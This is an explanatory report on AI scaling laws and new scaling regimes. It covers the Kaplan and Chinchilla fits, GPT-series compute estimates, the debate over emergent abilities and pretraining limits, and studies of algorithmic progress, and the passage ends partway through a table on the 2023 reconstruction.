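# Scaling laws and new scaling regimes: the two routes by which AI capabilities have advanced

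## What is a scaling law, and what counts as a new scaling regime?

In artificial intelligence, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it, chiefly computation, data and model size. The scaling laws that researchers found for language models around 2020 were smooth enough that a developer could train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and estimate how well a far more expensive model would perform. Much of the progress since then came from moving along such curves by using more of these resources. Some of it came from new methods that follow a different curve, or that improve with a resource nobody had scaled before. The distinction matters for forecasting because forecasters can extend a known curve but not one that hasn't been discovered yet.

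### Pretraining, loss and compute

Training a language model begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a very large body of text to a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and treats most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

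The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over all the tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 1% gives 4.6, and 100% gives zero, so lower is better. Papers also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. It cannot reach zero on real text, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose.

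Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at six operations per parameter per token, a rule of thumb the field still uses. Two of these operations make the prediction, and about four work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 operations. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, according to a joint post by writers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Later stages of training can now also use a great deal, so the meaning of a compute figure depends on which stages it covers.

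### The power law

The usual formula for loss as a function of compute is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. A sets how high the curve sits above the floor, and the exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

Subtracting E and taking logarithms of both sides gives

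log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. That is why these charts use logarithmic scales on both axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by a constant, usually ten. If the chart shows the whole loss and E is not zero, the line bends and levels off as it nears the floor.

A small difference in the exponent α makes a large difference to how much a given improvement costs. If α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, about a million. If α = 0.15, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%, and halving it takes only about a hundred times the compute.

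### The two founding measurements

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, drawn from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. The exponents were 0.076 for size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. At a fixed parameter count, loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of network depths and widths. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten before the loss reached zero. They did not include a floor on the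 loss in their fits, so E is zero in the formula above.

They also worked out how to divide a budget, and concluded that most of any increase should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways. All three pointed to growing model size and data in roughly equal proportion. Their fitted formula separates the two:

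L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the floor, the second is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. This small difference in loss accompanied a rise from 60.0% to 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects.

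Part of the disagreement came from method. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the earlier team had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the model's adjustments as training proceeds) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the gap to the earlier team leaving some parameters out of its count and working at small scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann's team reported, but the equal-proportions result has held up better.

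Hoffmann's formula implies that reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−0.15) if the developer always divides the compute budget optimally. That looks three times as steep as Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, but most of the difference arises because Kaplan's exponent describes the total loss. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Hoffmann's formula gives a total loss of 2.58, of which 0.89 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the total to about 2.32, a fall of 10%, which is almost exactly what Kaplan's law predicts. At Chinchilla's size, only 0.25 of the total loss of 1.94 is reducible, so the same tenfold increase lowers the total by only 4%. Anyone comparing exponents from two papers has to check which loss each one describes.

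A loss floor applies only to the kind of text it was estimated from. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measures its models on material from its own codebase. Its 2023 model GPT-4 scores about 0.91 on that material, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That is far below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69, partly because code is more predictable than general text. Chinchilla encoded a sample of code from GitHub at 0.337 bits per byte and a sample of web pages at 0.667. The way a model splits text into tokens also affects the loss, so losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text in the same way.

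### Four things a new idea can do

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed method and a growing budget. To compare methods, researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If it would need five times as much, the gain is 5. Some writers use the term "effective compute" instead. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses it to mean the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without the innovation.

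New ideas differ in how they change the curve, and the compute-equivalent gain behaves differently in each case.

| Effect of the idea | Change in the formula | Compute-equivalent gain as training compute grows | New scaling regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the curve by a constant factor | A falls, α stays | Stays the same | No |
| Makes the curve steeper | α rises | Grows | Yes |
| Adds a resource to scale | A new variable joins C | Depends on how much of the new resource developers spend | Yes |
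| Gives a one-off gain | A single step up on some tasks | No steady pattern | No |

If an idea lowers the curve by a constant factor, the new line is parallel to the old one on the log-log chart. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the old A to the new A, raised to the power 1/α. For example, if a better training recipe cuts the reducible loss by 10% at every scale, the old recipe would need about twice the compute to match it when α = 0.15, and about eight times when α = 0.05. A small improvement in loss is worth more compute when the curve is flatter, so small changes can save a developer large sums even though further spending reduces the loss no faster than before.

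The advantage of a steeper curve grows with compute. If an old method with α = 0.05 and a new one with α = 0.06 tie at some small budget, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is only 1.6 at ten times that budget, but 4 at a thousand times and 16 at a million times. Below the tie the new method is worse, so a laboratory that tests only small models could discard it. Improvements whose compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute are called scale-dependent innovations. Hoffmann and colleagues urged the designers of future models and training methods to seek steeper curves by raising the two exponents in their formula.

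Other ideas add a new axis of scaling. The standard example is test-time compute, the computation a model spends while it works on a task. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the developer's procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Epoch AI explains that this training allowed o1 to reason for longer before it answered. Developers could then scale both the reinforcement learning and the length of the reasoning. The gains from either need not appear in the pretraining loss, so someone watching only that curve would have missed the change. OpenAI reports, according to a summary by overfeed.news, that reasoning step by step does not reduce the perplexity a model achieves.

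One-off gains are harder to recognise because they can look just as impressive in the short run. A model with a calculator largely stops making arithmetic errors, but a second calculator adds nothing, and a larger model that already multiplies correctly gains little from the first. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveys techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a tool. The one-time cost was under 10% of the cost of pretraining in every case, and often under 0.1%. The survey also covers generating several answers and choosing the best, which belongs elsewhere in the table because the number of attempts is a resource that can grow. A user can ask for ten answers or ten thousand.

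Placing an idea in the table requires measurements at several budgets. A comparison at a single budget cannot distinguish a lower curve from a steeper one, because both give a lower loss at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that at large scale they had only two comparable runs, Gopher and Chinchilla. Those runs show that dividing the budget differently saved compute at that scale, but not how the saving changes with a larger budget. The same team also found slight curvature in its results, so even a single method may not follow a perfectly straight line. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) add in *(Mis)Fitting* that how a curve is fitted can change a study's conclusions.

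### A test for loose language

In this report, a scaling regime is a method of training or running a model, together with the resource that developers increase and the curve that performance then follows. Kaplan and colleagues use "regime" differently, for the diminishing returns that set in when a developer enlarges the model but not the dataset, or the reverse. Those returns still follow the same scaling law, and developers run into them by allocating resources poorly. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses a broader term, "paradigm", for the whole practice of getting progress from ever larger systems, in contrast to the search for better architectures that occupied most researchers before the 2020s. Everything from GPT-3 onwards could count as one paradigm in that sense.

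The word "steeper" can also mislead. In December 2024, Willison (2024) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that scaling was continuing and "if anything the curve has steepened", provided one counted computation during use as well as during training. By the definitions above, Clark was describing a second resource, computation during use, and the exponent on training computation may not have changed.

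Three questions cut through most of this. What are developers increasing? What curve results? Did anyone know that curve before?

A larger model trained with Hoffmann's recipe uses more compute and follows a published power law, so it is an advance along an old curve, however striking the model turns out to be. With o1, developers increased reinforcement learning and thinking time, and the resulting curve was new for general-purpose language models. It stopped being new once the returns to longer thinking were public. After that, a successor given ten times as much thinking time was moving along a known curve, just as a larger GPT-3 would have been.

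A chart of performance against the date cannot by itself show a new scaling regime, because time is not a resource that a developer can buy. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The slope of that trend does not show whether compute grew faster on the old curve, a series of ideas each lowered the curve, or the exponent increased. Any of these could make loss fall faster per year.

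### Measuring capability across regimes

Pretraining loss can miss the gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so comparing regimes requires measuring what models can do. Two such measures are common in the literature.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks. The statistical method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. It comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams. The units are arbitrary, so *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, with many benchmarks of its own. AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, according to a reference page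 titled *Epoch AI*.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR devised the measure and sets most task lengths by timing people who complete the tasks successfully. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these timings probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people tested know less about the task's setting than a professional doing similar work in their own job. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model takes or can work alone.

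## How far did the pretraining curve carry language models, and why did smooth gains look like jumps?

OpenAI's GPT series is the main example of progress along an existing scaling curve. Between 2019 and 2023, the company kept one basic method, pretraining a transformer, and raised training compute several thousandfold. Loss fell about as smoothly as the scaling laws implied, but on some tasks the models did no better than guessing through several increases in scale and then improved abruptly. Researchers still disagree about what those jumps mean.

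### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls it a direct scale-up of the company's first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, and it could answer questions, summarise and translate at a rudimentary level without being trained for those tasks. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI argued that such tasks are a subset of general text prediction, so performance on them should improve further with more compute and data.

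GPT-3 tested that expectation a year later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes its training as a fairly straightforward scaling up of model size, data and training time. Its loss stayed close to Kaplan's power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute. The new ability was few-shot learning, in which a user puts some worked examples into the prompt and the model does the next one without further training. Small models benefited little from the examples. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, adding examples to the prompt cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%, to 86.4%. People could tell GPT-3's 200-word news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 76% for the smallest model in the series.

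The sharpest jump came in arithmetic. The second-largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10% of everything harder. The full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. Memorisation explains little of this, because Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data.

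OpenAI published neither the size nor the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates the compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, but rates the estimate as low-precision. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model with GPT-3.5, which came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. On a calculus exam marked out of 5, the score rose from 1 to 4. Other results hardly changed. Both models scored 4 out of 6 for writing on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

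| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model | Examples of new abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 1–4 × 10^21 | | Writing a coherent page; rudimentary translation and question answering |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | roughly 80 to 300 times | Picking up a task from examples in the prompt; three-digit addition |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.1 × 10^25 | roughly 70 times | High marks on many professional and academic exams |

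The range for GPT-2 reflects differing estimates. The lower end follows from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which puts 10^27 operations at a million times the compute used to train GPT-2.

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is a purer example of the first route than the step to GPT-4, because little changed apart from scale. By the time of GPT-4, developers had learned from Hoffmann's team how to divide compute better between model size and data, and OpenAI disclosed nothing about its data or training method, so some of the gain probably came from a lower curve rather than from more scale. OpenAI also adjusted GPT-4 after pretraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it found that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams without that stage, so the exam results came mainly from pretraining.

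### The GPT-4 forecast

GPT-4's training run was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods that behaved predictably across scales and used small models to forecast the large one. To predict GPT-4's final loss, its researchers fitted a power law with a floor to models trained on at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is at most about 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly what GPT-2 took. They made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of its partial results. They measured loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the fitted curve.

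The researchers also forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. The trial models in this case used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and their results fitted a power law approximately:

average of −log(pass rate) = A·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and A and k are constants. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

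OpenAI's forecast covered only problems that every trial model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because the researchers couldn't measure very low pass rates. The method extrapolates from small models' successes, so it works only for tasks at which they already succeed occasionally.

Performance on some tasks got worse as models grew. One such task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models' scores fell with size, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a forecaster who extended the earlier scores would have got the direction wrong. The technical report contains no advance forecast of the exam results, although they made the model famous.

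### Why steady gains can look sudden

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, completes the task 0.9^20 ≈ 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A nine-point gain on a test of single steps would therefore appear as a seventy-point gain on a test of the whole task.

Under a power law, the error rate per step halves each time compute grows by a fixed multiple. Each row in this table represents one halving.

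| Error rate per step | Success on one step | Success on 20 steps | −log of 20-step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.004% | 10.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 1% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% | 0.25 |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second about one. Two halvings later, the model succeeds more than a third of the time, but someone who had seen only the first two results could easily conclude that the method doesn't work for this kind of task.

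The last column shows why OpenAI forecast the logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm turns a product of 20 factors into a sum, and the result roughly halves from one row to the next, much as a power law would. But forecasting this way requires measuring the success rate in the early rows, and at 0.004% it would take about 27,000 attempts on average to see one success.

Longer tasks also become feasible later. A 20-step task reaches 50% success when reliability per step passes 96.6%, while a 200-step task requires 99.65%. Steady improvement in reliability per step can therefore produce a long series of apparent breakthroughs, each on a longer task than the last.

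Real mistakes are neither independent nor evenly spread. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that they cluster at a small number of key tokens, while grammar and context make the others nearly certain. It uses this to criticise a well-known argument that language models must fail at long outputs because a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance of 100 correct tokens in a row. If errors cluster, the exponent in that calculation should be the number of key decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens. Models also correct themselves partway through an answer. If the 90% model in the example caught and repaired nine of every ten mistakes, its error rate per step would drop to 1% and its success on the whole task would rise from 12% to 82%. A new habit of checking can raise the final score as much as a large improvement in the underlying skill, so the score alone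 doesn't show which one happened.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The jumps are usually called emergent abilities, a name from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples, with the training compute at which each first appeared. Three-digit addition appeared in the GPT-3 series at 2.3 × 10^22 operations. Four- and five-digit addition, and better-than-chance results on MMLU, took 3.1 × 10^23. They noted that better data could lower these thresholds.

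Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause, and proposed a different architecture. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model of the same general type as GPT-3, and it beat chance without that change. Training PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about eight times as many as GPT-3.

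Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their model applies the 20-step calculation to tokens. If loss per token falls smoothly, the probability of a correct token, e^(−loss), rises smoothly. The probability of getting L tokens in a row right is that probability raised to the power L, which stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. Multiple-choice tests distort progress differently, because a question counts as wrong until the right option becomes the most probable one. A rise in that option's probability from 24% to 26% can therefore change the score on the question from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point with an underlying score that grows smoothly with the logarithm of scale and shows a jump only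 when a pass mark is applied.

Schaeffer's team tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they kept the models' answers but changed the scoring from all-or-nothing to the number of tokens that would need correcting, the jump disappeared. After adding many more test questions, they found that even the small models beat chance under the original scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact-match scoring or all-or-nothing scoring of multiple-choice questions. The team also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

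Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, finding that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks kept improving while accuracy was still near chance. They still argued that the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks that involve no chain of steps. Schaeffer's account of multiple-choice scoring could explain those jumps, but testing whether it does requires measuring the same tasks with a continuous score.

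*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30 models at equal loss. The models ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters and were all trained on the same mixture of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 benchmarks, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent and two sets of maths word problems), performance stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

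Du and colleagues repeated the measurement on the two exam benchmarks with continuous scores, and the threshold remained, most clearly in the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, did improve before the threshold, as expected from Schaeffer's argument that all-or-nothing scores can make smooth gains look like jumps. But a predictor that gives each of four options 25% already scores 0.75, and the models did no better than that until loss fell below 2.2. Before then, they were only learning to spread probability evenly across the options, which takes no knowledge of the subject. A smooth curve on a continuous score can therefore hide a real threshold.

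This is the best evidence that some thresholds are real, but it is narrow. Du's team did not rescore the maths problems with a continuous measure, and those are the tasks where errors would compound over several steps. The figure of 2.2 does not apply to models trained on other text. Du's team also warned that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

Later work has added detail without settling the question. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions fell and then rose, while results on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. At first the two trends offset each other and the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once results on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo used this pattern to predict where the sharp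 rise would begin, so at least some emergent abilities are predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. Knowing how the correct answer's probability will grow isn't enough to predict the score, because a wrong option may still be more probable.

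*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, which are hard to explain as an effect of scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mathematical form of a score matters less than what the score means for the task. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers gains nothing from an answer with three of its four digits right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent textbook, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

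A jump in ability is not by itself evidence of a new scaling regime, whichever side of this dispute is right. If Schaeffer is right, the model improved smoothly and the scoring produced the jump. If Du is right, the model crossed a real threshold, but it did so because its loss kept falling along the usual curve. In both accounts, developers used the old method and the old resource.

### The wall debate and GPT-4.5

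In late 2024 the argument shifted to the pretraining curve itself. The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known proponents of scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that "everyone is looking for the next thing". Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, thought it was too early to declare model scaling over. They added that industry leaders' forecasts deserved little trust in either direction, because those leaders had reversed their position almost overnight and had a financial stake in whatever they predicted.

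In 2020, researchers noticed that doubling a model's size had raised its LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and concluded that ever larger hardware and datasets were "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the best previous score by 8 percentage points without examples in the prompt, and by 18 with them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model to that point, in February 2025. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks". The company instead emphasised its general knowledge, creativity and emotional intelligence. Many people were disappointed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw that as a disaster.

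Some of the disappointment may be due to a smaller increase in compute than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, a technical writer's notes on the model, reports that members of the OpenAI team said each whole number in the GPT series conventionally stood for a hundredfold increase in compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, only three times GPT-4. A calculation that assumes three months on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips gives about 3 × 10^26, or 14 times GPT-4. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.15, three times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 15%, and 14 times cuts it by 33%. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have cut it by almost half, even without a better recipe. On either estimate, the old curve predicts a smaller improvement for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4.

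xAI's Grok 3 is harder to explain this way. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 22 times GPT-4's. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) judged that neither Grok 3 nor GPT-4.5 seemed dramatically better than models trained with far less compute. He offered several reasons that don't require the curve to have flattened. xAI's methods were probably behind those of its rivals, and Grok 3 looked too small for the compute used to train it, perhaps because a smaller model is cheaper to run. GPT-4.5 was better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but its size made it inconvenient to improve with reinforcement learning. He also took seriously reports that developers were running short of good text, but thought one couldn't tell from public evidence whether they lacked text or were gaining little from the text they had.

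The main reply to the wall claim was that developers had moved their spending to where it produced larger gains. Greenblatt thought that scaling up reinforcement learning currently gave better returns than scaling pretraining. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, fits this account. It was the first GPT model to use less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes the choice largely to time pressure. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and the experiments needed to improve a model after pretraining are slower and more expensive on a large one.

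Chips were scarce too. You's estimate was that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 operations, roughly 100 times as many as GPT-4 used, would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. *Transformer* described the result as a pause in the growth of pretraining.

Developers would do fewer giant training runs if they shifted their spending or if the curve flattened, so their behaviour in 2025 could not show which had happened. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham later found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026, whereas it should have levelled off if pretraining had stopped working at around the level of GPT-4.5. This rules out a hard limit at that level, but more compute on the old methods may still have become a poor investment, with better methods producing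 most of the later fall.

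## Which inventions lowered the curve, and which made it steeper?

Between 2012 and 2023, researchers changed almost every part of how language models are trained. By most estimates, these changes together reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of several each year. Until recently, nobody had worked out which changes produced the reduction, or whether small models benefited as much as large ones. The best evidence now suggests that many changes lowered the curve a little and very few made it steeper, but those few account for most of the reduction at large scale.

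### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most people start from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), where Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula to results for about 230 models on standard test texts. Their version makes parameters and data more effective each year. In their preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that trend implies about a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so they attributed more of the improvement to scale than to new ideas.

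No one has observed a saving of that size. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000× in their data, and they warned that some innovations might help only at large scale. They could not tell whether this was so, because formulas with exponents that changed over time fitted the data about as well as formulas with fixed exponents. Their method also could not separate better algorithms from better data.

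A thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows why fixed exponents matter. Suppose a new design is N times as efficient as the old one at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Developers adopt it in 2018 and then only make their models larger. A method like Ho's would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms between 2018 and 2025, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

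Something like this may have happened with the transformer. Ho's team estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2×, but their formula gave transformers a nearly constant advantage at every scale. If the true advantage kept growing with scale, the formula would have counted that growth as general progress over time. A later estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also assumes that innovations shift the curve without changing its slope, and leaves testing that assumption to future work.

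### Testing the changes one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablation experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000× gain. They swapped one component at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer for an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

The largest gain, 1.87×, came from normalising the numbers passing through the network (rescaling them) before each block instead of after it. AdamW, the usual procedure for adjusting parameters, gave 1.67× over the older and simpler plain gradient descent. Rotary encoding, a way of representing each token's position, gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

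These gains also overlapped. Four of the changes made to transformers since 2017 should have been worth 3.55× together if their separate gains multiplied, but when the team reverted all four at once, the difference was only 1.33×. Ablations can exaggerate the value of each part. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits.

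At this small scale, all the tested changes together, including the move to transformers from the network design that preceded them, came to 7.9×. The team then added published estimates for three things it had not tested: better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. This raised the total to about 76×, but Ho's figure is 290 times larger.

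### How an advantage grows with compute

Gundlach's team looked for the missing gains in changes whose benefit grows with scale. The main candidate was the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017, to the transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly.

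The team trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer with the four post-2017 changes reverted had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all of the steepening came with the original transformer.

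The effect of a steeper curve can be worked out exactly. Suppose an old method with exponent α and a new one with exponent rα reach the same reducible loss at compute C₀. If a developer trains the new method with compute C, the old method matches it when

(C_old/C₀)^(−α) = (C/C₀)^(−rα)

Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C_old/C = (C/C₀)^(r−1)

If the new exponent is 1.2 times the old one, as in the earlier example of 0.06 and 0.05, the gain is (C/C₀)^0.2, or about 4 after a thousandfold scale-up. For the older-style transformer compared with the LSTM, r is about 1.33, so the advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute and is multiplied by more than 90 with a millionfold increase.

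In this example, nobody invents anything after the two methods tie. Most of the new method's benefit comes afterwards, as developers spend more on compute, so the second route to progress depends on the first. If compute stopped growing, the gain from an invention already in use would stop growing too.

### The reconstruction for 2023

Gundlach's team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the team could account for a saving of about 3,360×.

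| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute divided as Kaplan recommended | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |

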